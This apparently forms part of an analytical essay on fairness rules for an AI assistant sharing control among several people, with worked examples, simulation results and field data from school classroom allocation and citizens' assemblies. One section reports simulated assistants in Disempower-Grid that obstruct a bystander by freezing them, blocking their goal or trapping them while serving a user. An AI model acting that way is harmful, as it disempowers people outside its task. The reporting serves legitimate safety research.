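### When one person's control takes nearly everything

Arrow's medical example has a close parallel in control. Suppose a robot can give ten residents a total of 100 hours of help a week, and each resident has a floor of 2 bits of control. Nine have 1.5 bits without help and gain 0.5 bits from each weekly hour. The tenth is almost completely paralysed, has no control without help and gains 0.02 bits from each hour. The robot could meet any one person's floor, but it would need 109 hours to meet all ten floors.

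| Rule | Hours for the tenth resident | Tenth resident's control (bits) | Control of each other resident (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 10 | 0.20 | 6.50 |
| Maximin or leximin | 93.4 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Total-shortfall rule | 91 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Weighted priority, ξ = 1 | 31.9 | 0.64 | 5.28 |
| Weighted priority, ξ = 3 | 72.9 | 1.46 | 3.01 |

Compared with equal hours, leximin raises the tenth resident's control by 1.67 bits and lowers everyone else's by 4.63 bits. It also leaves all ten residents below their floors, although nine hours would be enough to bring nine of them up to their floors.

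With equal hours, the tenth resident can barely affect anything, while each of the others can choose among about 90 outcomes. Many people would accept a large loss to the others to change that. The last part of the transfer is harder to defend, because compared with weighted priority at ξ = 3, leximin uses another 20 hours to give the tenth resident 0.41 more bits, and each of the other nine loses 1.14 bits.

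The total-shortfall rule gives the tenth resident almost as many hours as leximin does, because it assigns no value to control above the floor. Once the other nine have 2 bits each, only hours given to the tenth can reduce the shortfall, so the remaining 91 go there. Even if the robot had 109 hours, enough to meet every floor, it would have to give 100 of them to the tenth resident to do so. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to reconsider the floor or limit how many hours one person can receive, as well as choose a fallback rule.

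### Capping control at the floor

Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma rules out a perfect compromise under their conditions, so any change that makes leximin less harsh has a drawback. One modest change is to ignore control above the floor before applying leximin. With floors of 3 bits, plans A, B and C become (2, 2, 2), (2, 2.5, 3) and (1.9, 3, 3). Leximin still selects B, because person 1 still has 2 bits under B and only 1.9 under C, and this difference decides the comparison between them.

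The cap also makes no difference to the ten residents, since leximin leaves them all below their floors. The cap helps when floors differ, because it stops a person with a low floor from rising above it while others are still below theirs.

But capped leximin ranks (2, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6) equally, so a robot could take 3 bits from the third person without benefiting anyone. The designer can prevent this by using uncapped control to break any remaining ties.

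### Allowing a small tolerance

Another option is to let the robot accept slightly less than the highest minimum. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) builds this into algorithms that pursue several objectives in a fixed order of priority. At each step, the agent keeps every action within a tolerance τ of the best on the first objective, then chooses among these by the second objective, and so on.

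If we maximise the lowest figure first and then the second-lowest, with a tolerance of 0.1 bits, we choose C. All three plans have a lowest figure within 0.1 bits of the best one, and C has by far the highest second-lowest figure.

The robot compares each plan with the best available one, so it can always choose. This avoids the cycle that arises when plans are compared in pairs and small differences count as ties. But the choice can depend on plans the robot does not pick. Given (2.00, 6) and (2.08, 5), it picks the first. If (2.16, 4) is also available, the first plan falls outside the tolerance and the robot picks (2.08, 5).

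Small losses can also add up. If the robot accepts a loss of 0.1 bits twenty times, and the same person bears it each time, that person loses 2 bits, which in plan B would be all of person 1's control. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the long run, their value-based algorithm loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the first objective, where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this limit is also 2. Their result is about a discounted total of rewards rather than a level of control, but the losses accumulate in the same way.

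A designer could instead set a limit on each person's total loss, measured from a fixed starting point. Once the limit is reached, the robot would go back to strict leximin and refuse opportunities just as good as the ones it accepted earlier.

### Weighing gains and losses

Under weighted priority, large enough gains to others can outweigh a loss to the worse off. Heitzig and Potham's objective is one version, and it picks C if ξ is below about 3.65.

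A formula in Arrow's review suggests another way to think about ξ. Arrow imagines someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society, who ranks policies by

(Σ Uᵢ^(−α))^(−1/α)

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and a higher α means more aversion to risk. As α grows, the ranking approaches maximin. If we use each person's number of outcomes as Uᵢ, this gives the same ranking as Heitzig and Potham's objective with ξ = α. A designer could therefore choose ξ by asking how cautious people would be if they did not know whose place they would take. That still doesn't produce a uniquely correct value. Parfit says of priority views in general that they do not specify how much extra weight to give the worse off, so people have to use their judgement.

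The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has proposed partial aggregation, which adds up people's claims but ignores those that are too small compared with the strongest competing claim. For example, suppose a person's claim is the number of bits they stand to gain or lose, and it counts only if it is at least a quarter of the largest competing claim. Between B and C, person 2 has the largest claim, at 3.5 bits. Person 1's claim of 0.1 bits is too small to count, so C wins.

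The same rule protects people from large numbers of trivial claims. If someone would lose 2 bits, no number of people who would each gain 0.4 bits can outweigh that loss. But three people who would each gain 1 bit can, even if the person who loses 2 bits would be left with none. Giving more weight to the claims of the badly off would raise the number of people required, but enough people could still outweigh the loss.

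This version can also rank options in a circle. Suppose the robot can give one person 4 bits, ten people 1.5 bits each, or 200 people 0.5 bits each. The ten people's claims outweigh the one person's, and the 200 people's claims outweigh the ten's. But a 0.5-bit claim is too small to count against a 4-bit claim, so the one person's claim outweighs the 200 people's.

### Helping as many people as possible

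The headcount rule needs no such weights. It is close to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1987 argument that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether they have equal amounts. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are only 40. Everyone would die if the units were divided equally, but eight people could survive if they got five each.

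Frankfurt's example is persuasive because four units are worth no more than none, but control is rarely like that. Someone with 2 bits against a floor of 3 can still choose among four outcomes, and the headcount rule would take that choice away if doing so brought one more person up to the floor. This is why it ranks (0, 3, 3) above B. In the case of the ten residents, it requires only that nine reach 2 bits, so it would allow the robot to leave the tenth with nothing.

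One can believe in a threshold without accepting this result. In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) rejects equality because of levelling down and objects that the priority view can favour small benefits to people already well off. He gives priority to people below a threshold, where compassion applies, and weighs their claims by how badly off they are, how many there are and how much each would gain. As a fallback rule, this would work much like weighted priority up to the floor, and the designer would again have to choose the weights.

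A simpler safeguard is to add a second, much lower floor to the headcount rule. With a lower floor of 1 bit for everyone, the robot would reject (0, 3, 3) and choose C, which brings two people up to 3 bits and leaves the third with 1.9. The robot could still face cases where it cannot meet even the lower floor for everyone, though less often, and the designer would still need a rule for them.

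## Simulations: what learning agents do under worst-off rules

In the examples so far, the robot chooses from a list of plans, with each person's control already worked out. A learning agent instead finds its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a reward, and that behaviour determines how much control people have. Researchers have simulated parts of this problem separately. Some have measured how an assistant affects a second person's control, while others have trained agents on maximin and related rules, but with rewards other than control.

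### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes, to study what happens to people an assistant is not serving. Each grid holds a user, a bystander and an assistant, whereas Heitzig and Potham's gridworld had only one human. The user and the bystander each plan the shortest path to their own goal, and whenever one arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. A box in the way stops them. An episode lasts 50 steps.

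Some assistants were rewarded for the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others for helping the user reach their current goal. Neither reward accounted for the bystander. Yang and colleagues also varied the assistant's abilities across four levels, with 100 random layouts for each. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random.

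| What the assistant can do | Reward: user's empowerment | Reward: user's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of reward made a large difference when assistants could move any box, but no significant difference when they had to stand next to a box to move it, although the layouts were the same. A bottleneck in the map is therefore not enough to predict harm. Yang and colleagues support this conclusion with a theorem, which shows that the bystander ends up with less control if the assistant favours the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to exceed any gains from its other behaviour. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it attributes the harm to the assistant's choices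 rather than to the layout.

Giving the assistant more abilities did not always increase harm. With the empowerment reward, the rate fell from 56 to 31 percent when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. With the goal reward, the power to freeze raised the rate to 96 percent. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. Their empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which would weaken the incentive to freeze anyone. The 27 percent figure may understate the harm, because the random assistant used for comparison has the same powers. It presumably freezes the bystander now and then too, which lowers the standard that the trained assistant has to meet.

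In the layouts with the greatest losses, the assistants obstructed the bystander in different ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, which is the disempowerment by omission described earlier. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

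A control floor would handle some of these cases better than others. A newly frozen bystander has 0 bits of empowerment over a three-step horizon, so a floor that must hold at every moment rules out freezing. But an assistant that stands on the bystander's goal may remove only one of the squares the bystander can reach, so a floor on empowerment could still hold while the bystander cannot get the one thing they want.

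Small grids are good for isolating causes. The layouts in each row of the table stayed the same and only the reward changed, so the gap between 27 and 96 percent must come from the reward. The percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders, because the program that generates the layouts is designed to put boxes around the user, and the definition of disempowerment counts any loss, however small. The simulated bystander also never complains, adapts or asks the assistant to move.

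### Adding up two people's control

In a further test, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant with the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which a person has to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them (96 percent), a far higher rate than in the random layouts.

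The joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the other 48 percent. Across all 106, the bystander collected significantly more reward and the user significantly less. In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, both people still did much better than with a random assistant.

This objective is a sum, not maximin. It ranks (3, 1) bits for the user and the bystander equal to (2, 2), and (3.5, 0.6) above both, whereas maximin ranks (2, 2) highest. The test therefore shows that including the bystander in the reward can help them and disadvantage the user, but it does not show what giving priority to the worse off would do.

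Maximin might not favour the bystander. In the 400 random layouts, the user starts hemmed in by boxes, so an assistant following maximin would probably free the user first, as would an assistant devoted to the user. The maximin assistant would turn to the bystander only once the bystander had less control than the user. Replacing the sum with the minimum would be a small change to the simulation, but Yang and colleagues do not report testing it.

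### Computing a maximin or leximin policy

For ordinary rewards, a designer can calculate the maximin policy exactly. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method, which describes a policy by how often it leads to each situation. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and let rᵢ(s, a) be the reward this gives person i. The task is then to

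maximize t, subject to Σ d(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a) ≥ t for every person i.

For the visit frequencies to be possible, the visits to each state must also equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. All these conditions are linear in d, so a standard linear programming solver can solve the problem. In each state, the resulting policy chooses an action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state.

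One example in the paper has one state and three actions, which give two people (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent always has to take the same action, maximin picks the third, with a minimum of 1. If it can mix actions, the best policy chooses each of the first two half the time, which gives each person an average of 1.5.

Leximin needs further rounds because maximin can leave ties. Suppose a robot divides its time between two actions that give three people (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 2) points per hour. Person 1 gets 1 point either way, so the highest possible minimum is 1. The robot achieves this by spending between a quarter and half of its time on the first action. Maximin ranks all these mixtures equally, from (1, 1, 1.5) to (1, 2, 1). In the next round, the robot keeps person 1 at 1 point and maximizes the lower of the other two scores. It does this by spending a third of its time on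 the first action, which gives (1, 1.33, 1.33).

Each round finds the highest possible minimum and fixes the figures of the people who cannot rise above it unless someone else falls below it. The next round repeats the calculation for the rest. Each round fixes at least one person's figure, because if the robot could raise each person separately without pushing anyone below the minimum, a mixture of those policies would raise everyone at once, and the minimum would not have been the highest possible. There are therefore at most as many rounds as people. The same procedure works for lotteries, where each person's figure is their chance of selection. A robot that must pick one plan from a short list can instead sort each plan's figures and compare them.

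The linear program requires full knowledge of the rewards and how each action changes the world. Park and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns a maximin policy without this knowledge. It searches for the weights, one per person, that minimize the highest achievable weighted total. This minimum equals the maximin value.

Even with the right weights, an agent can neglect one person. In the example with three actions, the right weights are one half each. Always choosing (3, 0) then achieves the best weighted total, 1.5, but gives the second person nothing. Park and colleagues avoid this by adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. With a bonus strength of 0.1, the agent picks each of the first two actions 49.8 percent of the time and the third almost never.

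### Why the method does not carry over to empowerment

Like Mandal and Gan's results, the linear program needs a fixed reward for each person in every state, but empowerment changes with the robot's policy.

Suppose a patient has a switch with two positions, and a robot controls a lamp. Under one policy, the robot turns the lamp on when the switch is up and off when it is down, and under another, it does the reverse. The patient has 1 bit of control under either policy. But if the robot tosses a hidden coin each time to decide which policy to follow, the lamp no longer depends on the switch, and the patient has 0 bits. If control were an ordinary reward, this mixture would score the average of the two policies, which is 1.

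For a single step, if a robot mixes policies in a way the person cannot observe, the person's empowerment is at most the average of what the separate policies give. Two policies can therefore each meet a floor of 1 bit while their mixture falls below it. The leximin procedure also loses its justification, because a mixture of policies that each help a different person is no longer guaranteed to help everyone. A designer can still train an assistant by trial and error, as Yang and colleagues did, but without a guarantee of finding the maximin policy.

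A simplified measure of empowerment can restore the linear structure. Yang and colleagues define empowerment under the assistant's actual policy, but they estimate it by having the person take one action, moving everyone at random for the remaining steps, and recording where the person ends up. For a given arrangement of people and boxes, this estimate is a fixed number, so a linear program could use it as a reward.

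The drawback is that the estimate ignores what the assistant is about to do. If the assistant's policy is to block whichever way the bystander turns, the bystander already has less control, but the estimate falls only after the assistant has moved into their way.

### The trap in averages

Even a correctly computed maximin policy can leave one person or another with nothing at every moment. Suppose a robot alternates between giving two people (0, 4) and (4, 0) bits. Each person has 2 bits on average, so maximin applied to the averages would prefer this to a steady 1.5 bits for both, as with the coin toss over where to leave the trolley. The mixed policy in Park and colleagues' example also gives one of the two people 0 at each step, although an action that gives both people 1 is available.

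The trap affects measurement as well as training. Yang and colleagues score an assistant by the bystander's discounted total over an episode. That total is nearly the same for a bystander who has a steady 1 bit and one who has 2 bits half the time and is frozen for the rest.

One remedy is to use the lowest figure at each step as the reward. With fixed rewards, the lowest figure is a fixed number for each state and action, so this is an ordinary learning problem with one reward. Alternating then scores 0 and the steady policy scores 1.5. But the agent can still make up for bad steps with good ones, so spending half the time at (4, 4) and half at (0, 0) would score 2, beating the steady policy.

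To protect people at every moment, a designer has to forbid every state and action that leaves anyone below some level m, then find the highest m at which the robot can still act. The designer can use the linear program for this too, by setting the forbidden visits to zero.

Some researchers see the ability to compensate people over time as an advantage. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives the agent a memory of what each person has already received. The agent follows a generalized Gini rule, which sorts people's totals and gives the lowest the greatest weight. In the paper's example, two people have received (10, 0) so far, the weights are 0.8 for the lower total and 0.2 for the higher, and the agent can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5).

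| Choice | Score from this step alone | Totals including the past | Score including the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent with a memory picks (0, 10), which is clearly fairer if the numbers are amounts of money. If they are amounts of control, someone has no say now because they had plenty before. People can save money for later, but a patient who could open every door yesterday cannot use that to open one today.

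Siddique and colleagues tested their agents on three tasks: managing two endangered species, gathering resources on a 5×5 grid and choosing advertisements for seven products. Their methods had the highest welfare scores in all three tasks, averaged over five training runs. In the resource task, the version that combined a memory with random choices produced more unequal results than their other methods because it collected more in total. This can happen under a rule that gives the lowest figure extra weight but not absolute priority. The "people" in these tests are species, resources and products, so the results are evidence about the learning methods and don't show how anyone would experience the policies.

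### Helping the worst off now and in the long run

Simulations in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) suggest that the simpler rule of having the robot always help whoever is worst off at the moment can work badly, even for the worst off.

In one simulation, several identical machines wear out, and a limited budget allows only some replacements at each step. The score follows the geometric Gini rule, so the machine with the lowest total counts twice as much as the next lowest, and so on. A machine that never cost anything would score about 20. The table shows results for two cost structures.

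| Policy | 2 machines, exponential costs | 5 machines, exponential costs | 2 machines, quadratic costs | 5 machines, quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 14.19 | 13.77 | 16.17 | 15.91 |
| Learned policy | 14.12 | 12.96 | 16.14 | 15.87 |
| Equal turns | 10.05 | 11.87 | 9.73 | 14.64 |
| Random | 9.67 | 8.95 | 10.15 | 11.98 |
| Most worn machine first | 5.84 | 10.01 | 3.11 | 9.25 |

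Prioritizing the most worn machine for replacement scored below random choice in three of these four cases, even though the score gives the most weight to the lowest total. Each decision affects later costs and wear, so putting the worst off first at every step does not necessarily give them the best long-run result.

A second simulation uses New York taxi data, and its score combines the platform's revenue with a fairness score for the drivers. With 60 taxis, a rule giving the lowest-income drivers priority for rides scored 260, compared with 421 for the learned policy. With 300 taxis, the scores were 318 and 602. This comparison is less direct than the first because the lowest-income rule used a fixed, high price while the learned policy also set prices, and because the score includes more than drivers' earnings.

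Tu and colleagues also prove that fairness need not lower the average outcome when people are interchangeable. Starting from any policy, a system can assign people to its roles at random, which gives everyone an expected outcome equal to the original average. No rule in a broad class that includes maximin ranks an unequal list of outcomes above an equal one with the same average. The best policy under all these rules is therefore the one with the best average, provided that it ignores people's identities. When the simulated platform broke this condition by always sending the lowest-numbered taxis first, while keeping the same overall plan, the average stayed similar and the fairness score fell.

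The theorem covers only what people can expect in advance. As with the trolley, people with equal expectations can still end up with very different amounts of control. The theorem also does not apply when people have different needs, as in the example of the ten residents, one of whom gains far less control from each hour of help. Maximin reduces everyone else's control most in such cases.

### Narrowing the choice instead of making it

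An agent can also learn several policies and leave the final choice to people. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, keep only policies that pass a test from the study of income inequality. They sort each policy's figures from lowest to highest and calculate running totals. They drop a policy if another dominates it, meaning that none of the other policy's running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

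In the three-plan example, A gives (2, 2, 2), B gives (2, 2.5, 4) and C gives (1.9, 6, 6). Their running totals are (2, 4, 6), (2, 4.5, 8.5) and (1.9, 7.9, 13.9). B dominates A, but neither B nor C dominates the other. The test also removes (0, 3, 3), whose running totals are (0, 3, 6). That leaves B, which leximin selects, and C, which its critics prefer. Leximin's choice always passes the test, because a policy that dominated it would have the higher figure at the first place where the sorted lists differ.

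The test does not guarantee anyone a minimum. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (8, 0) survives alongside (3, 4) because its total is higher. Similarly, (0, 7, 7) would stay on the list with B and C because its total of 14 just exceeds C's 13.9.

Researchers trained agents to plan transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with residents divided into two to ten groups by local house prices. Each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line satisfied. In Xi'an, their method scored higher than an algorithm without the fairness test on a measure that combines total reward with equality, whatever the number of groups. With ten groups, the other algorithm left more than 60 policies to choose from, while the basic version of their method left fewer than ten.

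Access to transport is closer to control than income is, because a new line adds to the places people can reach. But the reward counts the trips a forecast expects people to make, not all the trips they could make.

### When the constraints cannot all be met

None of these agents has to meet a floor. Robotics researchers have studied what to do when requirements cannot all be met, and one of their answers is a form of maximin. In *Collaborative Satisfaction of Long-Term Spatial Constraints in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehdifar, Dhullipalla and colleagues, 2025), each robot has requirements about its position, such as staying near another robot. A robot's margin is the amount by which it meets its tightest requirement, and is negative if the robot falls short. The robots move to the arrangement that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. If that margin is positive, every robot's requirements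 are met. If not, Mehdifar and colleagues call the result the least-violating arrangement.

Minimising the largest violation amounts to applying maximin to shortfalls from the control floors rather than to levels of control, and it can leave nobody satisfied. Suppose robot 1 must stay within 1 metre of a charger. Robot 2 must stay within 1 metre of robot 1 and within 1 metre of a door that is 6 metres from the charger. The largest violation is smallest when the robots are 2 and 4 metres from the charger, but then every distance is 1 metre too long and neither robot meets its requirements. If robot 1 stayed 1 metre from the charger, it would meet its requirement, and robot 2 could keep each of its two violations to 1.5 metres. The headcount rule would choose this second arrangement because one robot is satisfied instead of none.

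The robots do not use the exact minimum. They use a smooth approximation,

−(1/ν) × ln Σ e^(−ν × marginᵢ)

where a higher ν brings the result closer to the true minimum. This has the same form as Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power divided by ξ, if control takes the place of the margin. The approximation is at most ln(N)/ν below the true minimum for N robots, which becomes log₂(N)/ξ bits for N people. With three people and ξ = 3, the gap is at most 0.53 bits.

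This formula is practical because each person or robot contributes a separate term to the sum, so every robot can work with its own requirements without having to reveal them to the others. Mehdifar and colleagues tested the method only in simulations.

Another approach relaxes all the constraints together by the smallest possible distance. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that must keep its long-run costs within limits. Their algorithm alternates between finding visit frequencies that are possible in the agent's world and moving them to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. If no frequencies meet both conditions, the algorithm detects this and finds a policy that violates the constraints as little as possible. Grontas and colleagues note that few earlier works deal with such cases.

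Their method measures the distance between visit frequencies, not anyone's shortfall. A designer could apply the same idea to control by minimizing the sum of squared shortfalls. With floors of 3 bits, the sums are 3 for plan A, 1.25 for B, 1.21 for C and 9 for (0, 3, 3). This rule picks C, like the total-shortfall rule, but it puts (0, 3, 3) last instead of level with A, because squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total. The order stays the same if control is measured in outcomes instead of bits, although A and (0, 3, 3) are then almost level, at 48 and 49.

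Both methods rely on convexity, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. In the robots' case, this allows requirements to stay close together but not requirements to keep apart, such as those that prevent collisions. A floor on empowerment isn't convex either, as the example of the patient with the switch and the lamp shows. A robot that used either method on such floors could wrongly conclude that no policy meets them all, and switch to a fallback that sacrifices someone's control unnecessarily.

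## Field data: classrooms and citizens' assemblies

Leximin has come closest to practical use in a Californian school district that could not find classrooms for every applicant, and in the selection of citizens' assemblies. In both cases people either get a place or they don't, so leximin compares lotteries by each person's chance of a place, starting with the lowest chance.

### Classrooms for charter schools

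California law requires school districts to share their buildings fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. In 2014, an official from one of the state's largest districts asked researchers for a provably fair way to allocate unused classrooms. *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) describes the method they designed. Each charter school needs a fixed number of rooms and lists the sites it would accept. Charter schools had always turned down offers that split them between sites, so the method gives each school either all its rooms at one acceptable site or none.

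Classroom allocation closely resembles the problem of jointly unsatisfiable floors. Each school could have its rooms if it were the only applicant, but no allocation serves them all. In the paper's example, site A has one free room, site B has two, and four schools apply.

| School | Rooms needed | Acceptable sites | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | A or B | 75% |
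| 3 | 1 | B | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | B | 50% |

Schools 3 and 4 cannot share site B, so the best possible minimum is 50 percent. When school 3 wins, site B has a room left for school 2, and school 1 takes site A. When school 4 wins, schools 1 and 2 both need the room at site A, and each gets it half the time, so each has a 75 percent chance overall. The lottery could instead always give that room to school 2, which would raise school 2's chance to 100 percent and lower school 1's to 50. This would serve the same number of schools, but it ranks lower under leximin because the third-lowest chance drops from 75 to 50 percent.

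Kurokawa and colleagues prove that leximin has four properties in this setting:

- Proportionality: if n schools apply, each has a chance of at least 1/n. Giving all the rooms to one school at random would achieve this, and leximin's lowest chance cannot be worse.
- Envy-freeness: no school would do better with another school's allocation. If one would, moving a little of the other school's chance to it would raise the lower of the two figures.
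- Pareto optimality: no other lottery improves one school's chance without reducing another's.
- Group strategyproofness: no group of schools can all improve their chances by lying about their needs or the sites they would accept.

The last proof uses the fact that, under leximin, one school's chance can rise only if a school with an equal or lower chance loses. If every school in a group gained by lying, some honest school with an equal or lower chance must have lost. Returning to the original lottery would help that school without hurting any school at or below its new level, so the lottery chosen after the lies could not have been the leximin one.

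A school can still help others without lowering its own chance. In an example with nine schools, one school overstates its need by one room. Its own chance stays at 25 percent, two other schools' chances rise (one of them from 50 to 62.5 percent), and three schools' chances fall from about 42 to 33 percent.

Honesty is safe in this model partly because schools gain nothing from spare rooms. Control above a floor usually has some value, which can give people a reason to lie. Suppose one of the two patients on the ward has a second door that the robot does not know about, so she has 3 bits of control even with the trolley outside her main door. If she mentions it, the robot leaves the trolley there and both patients meet their floors. If she keeps quiet, the robot tosses a coin each day, and half the time both her doors are clear. The other patient then needlessly falls below the floor half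 the time.

The proofs also require that, when a lottery mixes several plans, the chance under the lottery is the average of the chances under each plan, weighted by how likely each plan is to be drawn. This holds for the chance of meeting a control floor if the robot announces which plan it drew. If it hides the draw, as in the switch and lamp example, the person may have no control under the mixture.

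### The cost in schools served

Giving every school a fair chance can mean serving fewer schools. Suppose a site has three rooms, one school needs all three, and three schools need one each. Under leximin, a coin toss decides between the large school and the three small ones, so each school has a 50 percent chance of getting its rooms, and two schools are served on average. The headcount rule would always serve the three small schools and never the large one.

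Kurokawa and colleagues show that the headcount rule, if it breaks ties at random, is envy-free and Pareto optimal, and that no single school can gain by lying. It fails only on proportionality, because a school with large needs may have no chance of having them met.

A proportional rule can serve an arbitrarily small share of the schools that could be served. Suppose a site has ten rooms, ten schools need one room each, and 100 schools need all ten. Leximin gives every school a 1 in 101 chance and serves about 1.1 schools on average, although the site could serve ten. With k rooms, k schools that need one room each, and k² schools that need every room, any proportional rule, not just leximin, serves at most two schools on average out of a possible k, so the share served approaches zero as k grows.

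Leximin falls less far short of the maximum in rooms filled than in schools served. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that it fills, on average, at least a quarter of the most rooms that any allocation could fill. In millions of randomly generated cases, the average was always at least half of that maximum.

In more realistic simulations, leximin served on average at least 98 percent of the maximum possible number of schools. The researchers generated cases with 5 to 300 schools, using the district's records to set how many rooms schools needed and sites had. But these cases had between 5 and 20 sites for every charter school, so serious conflicts were probably uncommon. The result suggests that leximin meets nearly as many minimums as possible when most can be met anyway, but it is weaker evidence about a ward where everyone depends on one corridor.

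The district never adopted the method. In January 2015 it asked charter schools to list acceptable sites, so that the researchers could compare leximin's allocations with those made by hand. It ended the collaboration in April, and the researchers did not learn why. They report that the word "lottery" had put people off and raised legal objections, even though many charter schools admit pupils by lottery. They advise using more technical terms, which seems a poor solution when people are supposed to understand and accept the rule.

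### Selecting citizens' assemblies

Leximin has been much more successful in citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, but usually only 2 to 5 percent respond, and some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily. So they set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw a panel that meets them.

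Quotas usually make equal chances impossible. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that needs five of each, each graduate has about a 6 percent chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 25 percent chance. When several quotas overlap, many lotteries satisfy them all, and some leave particular volunteers with almost no chance.

In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) present an algorithm that finds the leximin lottery over panels that meet the quotas. They compared it with an earlier method that added members one at a time and aimed only to satisfy the quotas. In one of the ten real assemblies they studied, 312 people volunteered for 35 places, so an equal chance would have been 11.2 percent. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.32 percent chance under the earlier method and a 6.7 percent chance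 under leximin.

Many volunteers shared these gains. In a typical assembly, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance of being selected under the earlier method than anyone had under leximin. The Gini index of inequality fell by 5 to 16 percentage points in nine of the ten assemblies. However, the earlier method was not designed to equalize chances, so this comparison does not show that leximin is better than other rules that are.

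By June 2021, one British organization had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels, and groups in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had also adopted it. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers turned the lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. Volunteers could check how many of the panels included them. A household robot could similarly list the possible plans and let the residents draw one.

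*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies the algorithm to AI training, using it to select a panel of 145 people from a pool of raters whose preferences train a model.

### When the quotas conflict

Quotas for citizens' assemblies are partly minimums for groups, and sometimes no panel can meet them all. This is a close practical parallel to an AI that cannot keep everyone's control above a minimum, but the documented solutions do not use leximin. In one of the ten assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied, the organizers had set conflicting exact targets and ranked them by priority. The researchers loosened the lowest-priority target by the smallest amount that made a panel possible.

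Software from the Sortition Foundation, the British organization that selected the 40 panels, looks for the smallest change to the quotas that would make them possible to meet, then stops and reports that change as a suggestion. This is similar to the total-shortfall rule, except that the shortfalls belong to groups. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) applies the same idea to members who drop out and tries to minimize how far the final panel is likely to deviate from its quotas.

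Organizers use leximin only after they have a workable set of quotas, to divide the chances of selection among individual volunteers. The 40 panels are therefore evidence that people will use leximin to share out opportunities, but not that they would choose it to decide which minimum to break. Organizers can also revise their quotas before they draw a panel, while a robot that discovers a conflict in a corridor may have to act before anyone can advise it.

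### Gaining a place by misreporting

Volunteers describe themselves when they sign up, and organizers cannot easily check every answer. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that leximin is vulnerable to false answers because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest. Volunteers with a rare combination of characteristics can therefore be guaranteed a place, and anyone who guesses which combination is rare can claim to have it.

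In a version of one of their examples, half of a ten-person panel must be graduates and half must support some policy. The 100 volunteers are 49 graduates who support the policy, 25 graduates who oppose it, 25 non-graduates who support it and one non-graduate who opposes it. To meet both quotas, a panel must have as many non-graduate opponents as graduate supporters. There is only one non-graduate opponent, so the 49 graduate supporters can have at most one place between them, and only on a panel that includes that person.

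The last column of the table gives the chance that one of the 49 would have after falsely claiming to be a non-graduate opponent.

| Rule | Non-graduate opponent | Each graduate supporter | Each other volunteer | Graduate supporter who lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 2.0% | 16% | 100% |
| Minimax | 19% | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 1.4% | 17% | 49% |
| Maximum entropy | 74% | 1.5% | 17% | 57% |

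Leximin guarantees the non-graduate opponent a place because this is the only way to give each of the 49 graduate supporters even a 2 percent chance. If one of the 49 lies, the panel can include two pairs instead of one, and leximin guarantees places to both the liar and the real non-graduate opponent.

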